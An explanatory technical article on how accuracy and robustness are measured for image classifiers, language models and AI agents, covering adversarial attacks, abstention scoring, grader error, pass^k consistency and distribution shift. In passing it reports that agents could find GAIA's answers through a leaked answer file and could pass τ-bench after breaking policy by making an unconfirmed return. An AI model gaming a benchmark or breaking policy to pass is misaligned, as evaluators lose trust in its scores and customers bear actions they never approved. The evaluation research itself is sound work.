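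The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a model with random components, tested with a version of AutoAttack for such models. RobustBench's rules exclude this model. The test used 20 random draws, fewer than the minimum of 50 that Talluri recommends for randomised defences because earlier tests with too few draws had overstated their robustness.

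A perfect score may be impossible because some altered images no longer show a recognisable version of the labelled object. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 model that scored 73.71%, then showed the 2,629 altered images it got wrong to three people and GPT-4. They judged 727 of the images invalid for this reason. Some looked like a different object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49%. The people's average accuracy on the full altered set would be about 90%, assuming they could correctly label every image the model got right.

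All three people were members of the research team, so the count of 727 is rough. It still suggests that changes within a limit of 8/255 can sometimes alter the correct answer, which is the flaw in Zhang and colleagues' example with the strips.

### Small changes and real threats

The same limit also excludes many changes that would matter in practice. For example, a dark spot added to a retinal photograph to imitate disease may cover only a few pixels, but it could change each of them by 150 steps or more, so a proof for changes of up to 8 steps would not apply to it. Cullen and colleagues make the same point about rotating or shifting an image, which can change many pixel values by large amounts but leave the picture easy to recognise.

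An attacker can choose whichever kind of change to the input works best, but a model that scores well for one norm may have learned to resist only changes measured by that norm. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when a test covers several kinds of change. He also cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks, each at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was lower than random guessing would achieve.

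Croce and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient", and they study it partly because it has other uses, such as making models easier to interpret. Whether it is necessary depends on the threat. An insurer that edits image files can control every pixel, so a failure at 8/255 is a weakness it could exploit. A patient in front of a camera can't make such precise changes, so the clinic would learn more from testing the classifier on photographs with dust, glare and poor focus.

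## How both are measured in language models and AI agents

A retinal classifier picks one answer from a short list and normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same photograph. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes text, and many questions have more than one acceptable answer. It usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. AI agents, language models that act through other software, can vary even more because each action affects what the agent sees next.

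The boundary between accuracy and robustness is also harder to draw. A chatbot's users may ask about anything in any wording, so a misspelt question could count as ordinary input or as a changed condition. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for an international standard, warns that many AI systems are hard to test because evaluators can't easily specify the relevant factors or keep them constant.

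Because a system's outputs vary between runs, let ρ(x) be the probability that it succeeds on task x in one run. Its accuracy is the average of ρ(x) over tasks drawn from a distribution P. A robustness test compares that average with the average after a change in wording, tools or other conditions. Both measurements require a rule for what counts as success.

### Questions with one right answer

Many tests of factual accuracy ask only questions with a single short answer. For one of its question sets, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) required each answer to be a name, a number or a specific term. The researchers excluded yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess, and chose facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date. Wikipedia also had to support every answer. These rules make grading easier by narrowing the range of questions, so a good score is weak evidence that a model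 will answer accurately about recent news or matters on which experts disagree.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of 1,000 such questions. It is a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA, which gave certain topics too much weight and contained some wrong reference answers, so that correct responses to those questions could be marked wrong. The researchers also improved the instructions for the automated grader, a language model that compares each answer with the reference. Models take the test without web search, so it measures how accurately they answer from their training alone. A chatbot with web search may have very different accuracy.

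### Scoring "I don't know"

If a test counts only correct answers, a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. According to Princeton University researchers who evaluate agents, OpenAI claims that hallucinations persist because evaluations reward guessing.

SimpleQA Verified reduces this incentive. As *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models, explains, the grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the final score is F1. With C correct answers, I incorrect ones and N not attempted,

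F1 = 2C / (2C + 2I + N).

Here recall is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and precision is the share it gets right among those it attempts. An unanswered question adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer. Here are two invented models on 100 questions:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Statistical accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always guesses** | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
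| **Abstains when unsure** | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55% | 66.7% |

F1 still rewards some guessing. Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2p to the numerator, where p is the probability that the guess is right. On a long test, this raises the score whenever p is more than half the current F1. The best model in *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 55.6% in September 2025. Guessing would therefore have raised its score whenever it had more than a 28% chance of being right, which is too low for a medical chatbot recommending a drug dose.

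A tester could instead subtract λ points for each wrong answer and give no points for abstaining. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the probability p of being correct is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is 90% when λ is 9. Choosing λ requires a judgement about how harmful a wrong answer is, as does choosing the weight on a missed melanoma.

The scoring rule also affects measured robustness. Suppose rewording the questions turns ten of the guessing model's correct answers into abstentions. The model's statistical accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, but its F1 falls only to 52.6%. If the ten answers had become false instead, both scores would have fallen to 50%.

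### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or medical summary can contain both true and false claims. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a text into short claims, checks each against a reference source and reports the share that the source supports. A text with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 90%.

An answer with only two claims, both supported, scores 100%, so this measure favours models that write very little. Researchers at Google DeepMind addressed this in 2024 by adding a form of recall. If a reader wants K facts and the answer contains S supported claims, recall is S/K, capped at 1. With K set at 20, the longer answer scores 90% on precision, recall and F1. The two-claim answer has a recall of 10% and an F1 of 18%. Someone has to choose K, and a suitable value for a biography would be too high for a question about opening hours.

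FACTS Grounding sets a stricter condition for its 860 long-form tasks. According to *Thomson*, the answer must be fully grounded in a supplied document, such as a legal or medical text. If each claim in a 50-claim answer had an independent 98% chance of being supported, the answer would pass 36% of the time. The actual pass rate could be higher because errors often occur together, as when one misread date makes several claims wrong.

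Both methods depend on the reference source. An accurate summary of a mistaken medical record would pass a grounding test and still mislead a doctor. A claim-by-claim score also counts a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong middle name, unless the tester weights the claims.

### Errors made by the grader

Checking thousands of long answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the grader. The Google DeepMind researchers found that their automated checker agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims. When they examined 100 of the disagreements themselves, they sided with the checker in 76, so the human labels were an imperfect standard for judging it. FACTS Grounding combines the judgments of three models from different companies, which can reduce the influence of one model's biases but won't remove errors that all three share.

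Suppose the grader accepts a share s of the right answers and rejects a share t of the wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is A, its measured accuracy is

sA + (1 − t)(1 − A).

If a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 78%, and 70% as 69.5%, so a true drop of ten points is measured as 8.5. The error can be larger if the changed condition also affects the grader. For example, if reworded questions lead the model to write longer, more persuasive answers, and the grader then rejects only 80% of the wrong ones, the measured drop is 5.5 points. A tester who checks the grader only on the original questions would not notice this.

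Some tests of agents don't need a language model to judge success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Each task was written so that company policy allowed only one final state of the database. However the conversation goes, the agent passes only if the final database matches that state and its messages contain any required information. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could still pass after breaking policy by making a return without the customer's confirmation.

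The answer key can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues restricted their tests to the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose for every agent, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. An agent may fail a task with a wrong answer key on every run, which lowers its accuracy without making its results vary.

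### Rewording and reformatting

HELM, a large evaluation of language models that Stanford researchers published in 2022, reported accuracy and robustness side by side. To measure robustness, Liang and colleagues made small changes to the inputs, such as typing errors and different capitalisation, and scored each model on its worst result across the versions of each question. This resembles adversarial accuracy, but it covers only a short list of changes, while adversarial accuracy covers every change within a set limit.

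Random outputs make a worst-case score difficult to interpret. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, however it is worded. If a tester runs five wordings once each, the model gets all five right only 59% of the time, so its worst-case score is 31 points below its accuracy even though rewording has no effect.

Comparing pairs of answers has the same problem. Two runs of the same question will have different outcomes with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), or 18% when ρ is 0.9. If a tester rewords a question and 18% of outcomes change, the cause may therefore be randomness alone. Repeating the original wording measures how often outcomes change by chance, a baseline that the stability tests for image classifiers usually didn't need.

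Formatting can affect a model's output as much as wording. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, cite research in which changing letter case or a separator drastically altered models' outputs. In their own tests, they rewrote the worked examples that precede a mathematics problem, and one model, Meta-Llama-3-8B, became much less accurate and often returned nothing. It might have been able to solve the problems, but not while also following the new format.

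The grading software can also introduce a formatting problem. For most prompts, Długosz and colleagues extracted the number after a fixed phrase or, failing that, the last number in the response. If a model gave the right answer and then repeated a figure from the question, the software could mark the answer wrong. A tester who looked only at the score might conclude that the model was less robust.

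### Changing the numbers in a problem

In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues instead changed the names and numbers in 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions. They made a template from each problem, generated 50 variants of it, and tested 25 models. Changing the numbers usually changes the correct answer, so a model that gave the same answer to every variant would be stable but wrong.

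The models generally scored lower on the variants, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning. They also tested adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit was smaller than average. Performance fell by up to 65%, partly because models used irrelevant numbers from the added clauses in their calculations.

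Accuracy can drop on problems with altered numbers for several reasons. Models may have seen the original problems in training, which would raise their scores on those problems without making them worse at new ones. The new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder. In that case, the test compares accuracy on easier and harder problems, and the drop isn't evidence that a superficial change confused the model.

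Długosz and colleagues repeated the test of altered names and numbers on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that doesn't treat variants of the same problem as independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in range. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

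The researchers then tried four other prompt formats on the eight models. Five models showed no significant difference between originals and variants under any of these formats. The remaining failures varied by model. For example, phi-2 did worse on the variants when it had to calculate in words, but not when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic.

These results weaken the general claim about reasoning, but they don't show that the other 12 models were robust. The study used only 100 original problems, and a score of 80% on 100 independent problems has a margin of error of about eight points, so a real drop of a few points could go undetected. All 20 models were also older and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results don't establish how current models respond. They are still a good reason to check whether altered problems are harder before attributing a lower score to a lack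 of robustness.

### Succeeding on every run

Average accuracy does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task would average 90% accuracy, and so would an agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Average accuracy** | 90% | 90% |
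| **Succeeds on all eight runs of a task** | 43% | 90% |
| **Succeeds on at least one of eight runs** | Almost 100% | 90% |

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the measure in the second row, where k is the number of runs. It is the average of ρ(x)ᵏ over all tasks. The older pass@k, in the third row, is the chance that at least one run succeeds. If average accuracy is a, pass^k lies between aᵏ and a, and the two agents are at opposite ends of that range.

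To estimate pass^k from n runs of a task with c successes, a tester calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

(c choose k) / (n choose k).

If nine of ten runs of a task succeed, nine of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 for that task is 20%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the eighth power would give 43%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average.

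In τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single run, but on only about 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally difficult for it, the second figure would have been about 2%. If it had always succeeded or always failed on each task, the figure would have stayed at 61%. GPT-4o therefore had both consistent and intermittent failures. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports the same pattern for a newer agent, whose success rate on retail tasks fell from 81.6% for one run to 56.1% for all four runs. If every task had been equally difficult for that agent, the second figure would have been 44%.

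Repeated failure can be the most common result on a particular kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports results for 13 agents on multi-stage analysis, with three attempts per task. On one group of tasks, 11 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11.1% of tasks. On another group, GPT-6-astra's pass^3 (the share of tasks passed on all three attempts) equalled its pass@3 (the share passed at least once), so it either passed all three attempts at a task or failed all three.

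One run per task can't separate the erratic agent from the steady one. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the uncertainty in a benchmark score into two parts. For M randomly chosen tasks with N runs each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

(τ² + w/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks and w is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), the variance between runs. For the erratic agent, τ² is 0 and w is 0.09. For the steady agent, τ² is 0.09 and w is 0. With 100 tasks and one run each, the standard error is three percentage points for both. Eight runs per task reduce it to about one point for the erratic agent but leave it at three for the steady one. To estimate the steady agent's accuracy more precisely, a tester needs more tasks.

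Some researchers apply pass^k to similar tasks instead of repeated runs of the same task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests ten instances of each type of office task. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of instances but handled all ten for 40.6% of task types. A company that wants to automate a whole type of task may find this measure more useful than one based on repeated runs. But a failure on one of the ten could mean the instance was harder or the agent was unlucky on that attempt.

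### Identical runs, reworded instructions and faulty tools

Rabanser and colleagues measured these kinds of variation separately. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models were tested on the 26 corrected airline tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning.

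The researchers ran each task five times to measure consistency. To test robustness, they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, introduced tool, login and other software faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of tools and data. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers and used a language model to check for harmful or forbidden actions.

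Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the success rate over the five runs of a task. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, one with four successes scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score. On GAIA, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, an agent with 12.9% accuracy and one with 79.2% both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency.

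An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for consistency, but with only five runs the formula would give it 0.2 on average, because some results will be lopsided by chance. An earlier version of the formula erred the other way, giving zero to every task with mixed results. Because of this correction, which Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains alongside the study's latest scores, consistency figures from the original preprint are not comparable with current ones. The team also closed three routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers or recognise the benchmark, including a file that contained the correct answers.

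Robustness is accuracy under the changed condition divided by ordinary accuracy, up to a maximum of 1. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, together with the benchmark pages, gives these results:

| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| **Outcome consistency** | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| **Robustness to faults** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Robustness to format changes** | 0.96 | 0.92 |
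| **Robustness to rewording** | 0.91 | 1.00 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy when tools failed and about a tenth when instructions changed, yet it often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another. On τ-bench, rewording did not reduce its accuracy, but its results still varied between runs. The corrected set in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* has only 26 tasks, so each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy.

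Faults and format changes had little effect on most agents. Rewording produced clearer differences, with scores on GAIA from 0.66 to 1.00. The ranking depends partly on scoring robustness as the ratio of accuracy after rewording to accuracy before it, rather than as the performance drop that ISO/IEC use. The agent with 12.9% accuracy scored 0.66, below the 0.88 of the agent with 79.2% accuracy, but it lost only about four percentage points, compared with nine or ten for the other.

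Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability, which they measured as the average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used also varied, especially on GAIA.

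Differences in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, complicate the comparison of consistency over time. The researchers set it to zero where they could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't offer that setting and ran with the provider's defaults. Newer reasoning models may therefore have had a source of variation that older models lacked. This could account for some of the weak progress in consistency, but the study can't show how much. The scores are still relevant to users of those models, who can't turn off the variation either.

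### Robustness, reliability or neither

Researchers use different names for success on every run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls it reliability, while *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a measure of "consistency and robustness". *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by average accuracy and calls the result robustness. This ratio is the chance that two more runs succeed if the first one did. It is 81% for the erratic agent and 100% for the steady one.

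A test measures robustness only if its conditions change. τ-bench is a borderline case because a language model plays the customer and may phrase the same request differently on each run. Yao and colleagues intended pass^k to cover these variations. Their pass^k scores therefore reflect both the agent's own randomness and its response to different wording, and pass^k alone can't separate the two effects.

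Reliability is a better fit, because it means working without failure for a given time under given conditions. Eight runs could replace the given time, but the conditions also include which tasks arrive. If eight customers bring different tasks, chosen independently at random, the erratic and steady agents each have a 43% chance of completing them all. The steady agent does better only when a task repeats. For a shop where most requests are new, the two agents are equally reliable in this sense, despite their very different pass^8 scores.

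The difference between these agents is therefore best called consistency, or stability between identical runs. The AI Act's requirement of consistent performance could also cover it. An evaluator could report pass^k as evidence of repeated success, along with the number of runs, the mix of tasks and anything that varied between runs.

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They describe this as a working approach to measurement, not a new definition. Classical reliability engineering needs a clear definition of failure, a known pattern of demand and specified operating conditions, and they argue that AI agents don't yet have these. In Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the group urged NIST to adopt the four dimensions in its guidance on testing language models. It also argued that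 repeated runs are essential for measuring consistency, whereas NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

The broad usage is closer to ISO/IEC 25059, which treats robustness as part of reliability, than to NIST's 2023 framework. Its main disadvantage is that a single reliability score can hide a serious weakness. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA, at 0.85, scored 0.77 on robustness to rewording. Its ordinary accuracy was 68.5%, so that score means it lost about 16 percentage points when instructions were reworded.

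Separate labels also help a company choose a remedy. It can run the erratic agent again if it can recognise a failed attempt and a second attempt does no harm. Retrying a search is usually safe, but retrying a refund might pay the customer twice. The steady agent would fail again on the same tasks, so the company would do better to identify those tasks and send them to staff.

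## Whether more accurate systems are also more robust

Robustness tests need extra data, which may be expensive or impossible to collect, as when a hospital hasn't yet installed its new camera. For some kinds of change, an ordinary accuracy score can nearly replace these tests, but for others the more accurate system may be the one that fails.

### When accuracy predicts performance after a shift

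Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They tested the models on images like those in their training data and on images with a distribution shift, then plotted the two scores against each other. In many cases the points lay almost on a straight line:

| Training images | Changed images | Models | R² |
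|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | New collection, made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| **ImageNet** | New collection, made in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| **Satellite images, 2002–2013** | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| **Wildlife photographs, pretrained models** | Photographs from other camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| **Wildlife photographs, other models** | Photographs from other camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

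R² is the share of the variation between models that the line explains, so 1 is a perfect fit. In the cases that Miller and colleagues examined closely, enlarging a model, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line.

The line is straight only after rescaling both scores with Φ⁻¹, the function that also gives the certified radius in randomized smoothing. Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple setting with two classes. If the shift moves the data in a random direction that has nothing to do with the classifier, then approximately

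Φ⁻¹(Acc(P′)) = s × Φ⁻¹(Acc(P)),

where s depends on the shift but not on the classifier. With s = 0.7, the value in one of their simulations, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 57.0% | 3.0 points |
| **80%** | 72.2% | 7.8 points |
| **90%** | 81.5% | 8.5 points |
| **95%** | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| **99%** | 94.8% | 4.2 points |

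More accurate classifiers are still more accurate after the shift, but they don't always lose less accuracy. With a five-point limit on the drop, as in the clinic's test, the 60% and 99% classifiers would pass and the three in between would fail. So even when the classifiers fall exactly on a line, accuracy is not a substitute for robustness, if robustness means maintaining the original level of performance.

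Finding the line also requires testing many models on the changed images. A developer can then use it to estimate how accurate a similar model will be under the same shift, without testing that model on those images. A hospital with one classifier and no Nikon photographs can't make this estimate because it has no line to work from.

### Effective robustness

If a model does well on changed images, that may only be because it does well on all images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, remove this effect by subtracting the score that ordinary accuracy would predict:

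effective robustness = Acc(P′) − β(Acc(P)).

Here β(a) is the expected accuracy after the shift for a standard model whose accuracy before the shift is a. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 ImageNet models trained without special robustness measures. A model whose accuracy after the shift equals β(a) has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the changed images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose standard models with the same ordinary accuracies would fall to 70% and 79% (these two figures are invented). The first model's effective robustness is then plus five percentage points and the second's is minus three, although the second model is still slightly more accurate on the changed images.

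A technique meant to improve robustness can thus raise effective robustness and still leave users worse off. Taori and colleagues tested models on neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people. On one set of videos, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they were that much more accurate on these frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But when the researchers compared models of one type with and without this training, the trained versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the same frames, because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this direct comparison, which they call relative robustness.

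Across 204 models, most methods meant to improve robustness helped little on photographs from new sources. Training on far more data sometimes helped, but on a new version of ImageNet it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5 at best. Effective robustness on that version had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. A good score on one robustness test is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another.

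These models are old, and the measure depends on which models define the line. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a similar pattern in models that combine several kinds of input. The more accurate models tended to remain more accurate when inputs were imperfect, but they had lower effective robustness.

### When the correlation breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images, the test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. For CIFAR-10 images with random noise added, the R² between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the noisy images was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images, which fits their theory.

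In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17, each for between one and ten rounds. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ordinary accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, and the pattern was much clearer with a training method that forces models to rely on different features. They also found the same inverse relationship, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

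Earlier studies could have missed this because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions from round ten, the reversal disappeared. Developers often keep whichever version scores best on ordinary validation data, which on Camelyon17 could mean discarding the version that works best at another hospital.

Shortcuts can explain the reversal, because a shortcut such as using grass to recognise cows raises accuracy only where cows and grass appear together. According to *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), using any correlation that helps prediction raises ordinary accuracy, even if the correlation fails elsewhere, so discouraging shortcuts often lowers that accuracy. The same trade-off can appear in models that process both images and text. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*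 (2025), researchers trained two such models on growing numbers of examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Both models improved on new kinds of misleading example and got worse on ordinary ones.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Accuracy can also be a poor guide to robustness even when the two don't conflict. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. These models may have learned different things, but their scores on that data don't show the differences.

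Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. On ImageNet, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

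They repeated the experiment with ten retinal classifiers, which again differed only in their random starting values, this time for the last stage of training. The classifiers' scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two had almost the same calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. There were only 287 images from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't explain the extra variation.

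This is compatible with the nearly perfect lines that Miller and colleagues found, because their models covered a wide range of accuracies, while the 50 copies had almost the same accuracy. A line that correctly ranks models with 60% and 90% accuracy may not help choose between two models at 76%.

A robustness result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a provider retrains its classifier with the same code and data, ordinary accuracy may stay the same while performance on a new camera changes. The provider could therefore train ten versions and keep the one that performs best on the new camera, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. It would need fresh photographs for the final test, because the chosen version's score may be partly due to luck.

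### Averages that hide a reversal

Even a strong correlation can be misleading if it combines different kinds of case. Suppose two classifiers are tested on 1,000 patients at a new hospital, and X had the higher accuracy at the original one:

| | X correct | Y correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 (700 patients)** | 560 (80%) | 574 (82%) |
| **Group 2 (300 patients)** | 285 (95%) | 240 (80%) |
| **Everyone** | 845 (84.5%) | 814 (81.4%) |

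X is better overall but worse for 70% of the patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing benchmarks for such groups. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which images each model classified correctly. They then used a program to search for a subset of the changed images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

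Across models, accuracy on ordinary test data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on chest X-rays from a new hospital system. On a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 new X-rays, the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with some conditions, including an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the area around it). The size of such subsets varied greatly between datasets. For drawings of objects in the PACS benchmark, the largest subset where the correlation clearly reversed had 250 of 3,929 images.

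The program searched for subsets where the correlation reverses, so it isn't very surprising that it found a small one. Two checks make the X-ray result more convincing. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the program hadn't simply collected difficult cases. A negative correlation still doesn't show how many more patients would get a wrong result from the better-scoring model. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the overall correlation "is often" an artefact of pooling, but softened this to "can be" in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

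They also tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets, and most of the correlations on the selected images were strongly positive. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

A tester who knows which groups matter can measure accuracy on each one directly. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a classifier with 57.3% accuracy on its worst group in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs where the background usually matches the species. To find the neglected images, Kumar tested the trained model's stability. A fixed perturbation changed its answers much more often for images whose background didn't match the species. Giving those images more weight in a new round of training raised accuracy on the worst group to 80.8%.

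Performance on small groups is hard to measure, though. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most datasets had only two validation examples for each minority group. Validation scores overestimated later test performance and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods that instead estimate performance without labels failed on groups with strong misleading correlations, although they worked when the groups were ordinary object categories.

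### A theorem about deliberate attacks

Miller and colleagues' explanation assumes that the shift does not depend on the classifier. An attacker chooses changes based on the classifier, so there is no reason to expect the same linear relationship. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that, for one kind of data, a classifier with high accuracy cannot also have high adversarial accuracy.

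In their model, each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

When d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of that average gives the right label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

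An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, or 0.06, cannot flip the sign of x₁, which is always +1 or −1. But the attacker can move the average of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on that average then fails 99.9% of the time.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, even one with unlimited training data. If ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, then

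adversarial accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| **99%** | 19% |
| **98%** | 38% |
| **96%** | 76% |
| **95%** | 95% |

This is because a classifier must choose between x₁ and the weak features when they point to different labels. In ordinary data this happens in about 5% of cases, and the weak features are right. A classifier with a 1% error rate can therefore follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label, while x₁ is still right in 95% of cases. The classifier follows x₁ in at most a fifth of those, or 19% of all cases. Making its permitted errors on other inputs would increase its accuracy under attack by less.

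The limit disappears if p is 1, because x₁ alone then gives perfect accuracy. The limit also doesn't apply to attackers who can make only smaller changes. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their task rules out a classifier that is both robust and very accurate. The attack is also strong enough to make a case look exactly like an ordinary case from the other class in which x₁ is wrong. Anyone who didn't know about the attack would have good reason to choose the other label. The strips in Zhang and colleagues' example have a similar problem.

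### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes don't overlap like this. They measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image of a different class, using the largest change to any colour value on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance |
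|---|---|---|
| **MNIST (handwritten digits)** | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| **CIFAR-10** | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| **SVHN (house numbers)** | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| **Restricted ImageNet** | 0.005 | 0.224 |

All four distances between classes are more than twice the attack limit. Yang and colleagues prove that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, some classifier has 100% adversarial accuracy against changes smaller than r. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. An image that moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its classification doesn't change.

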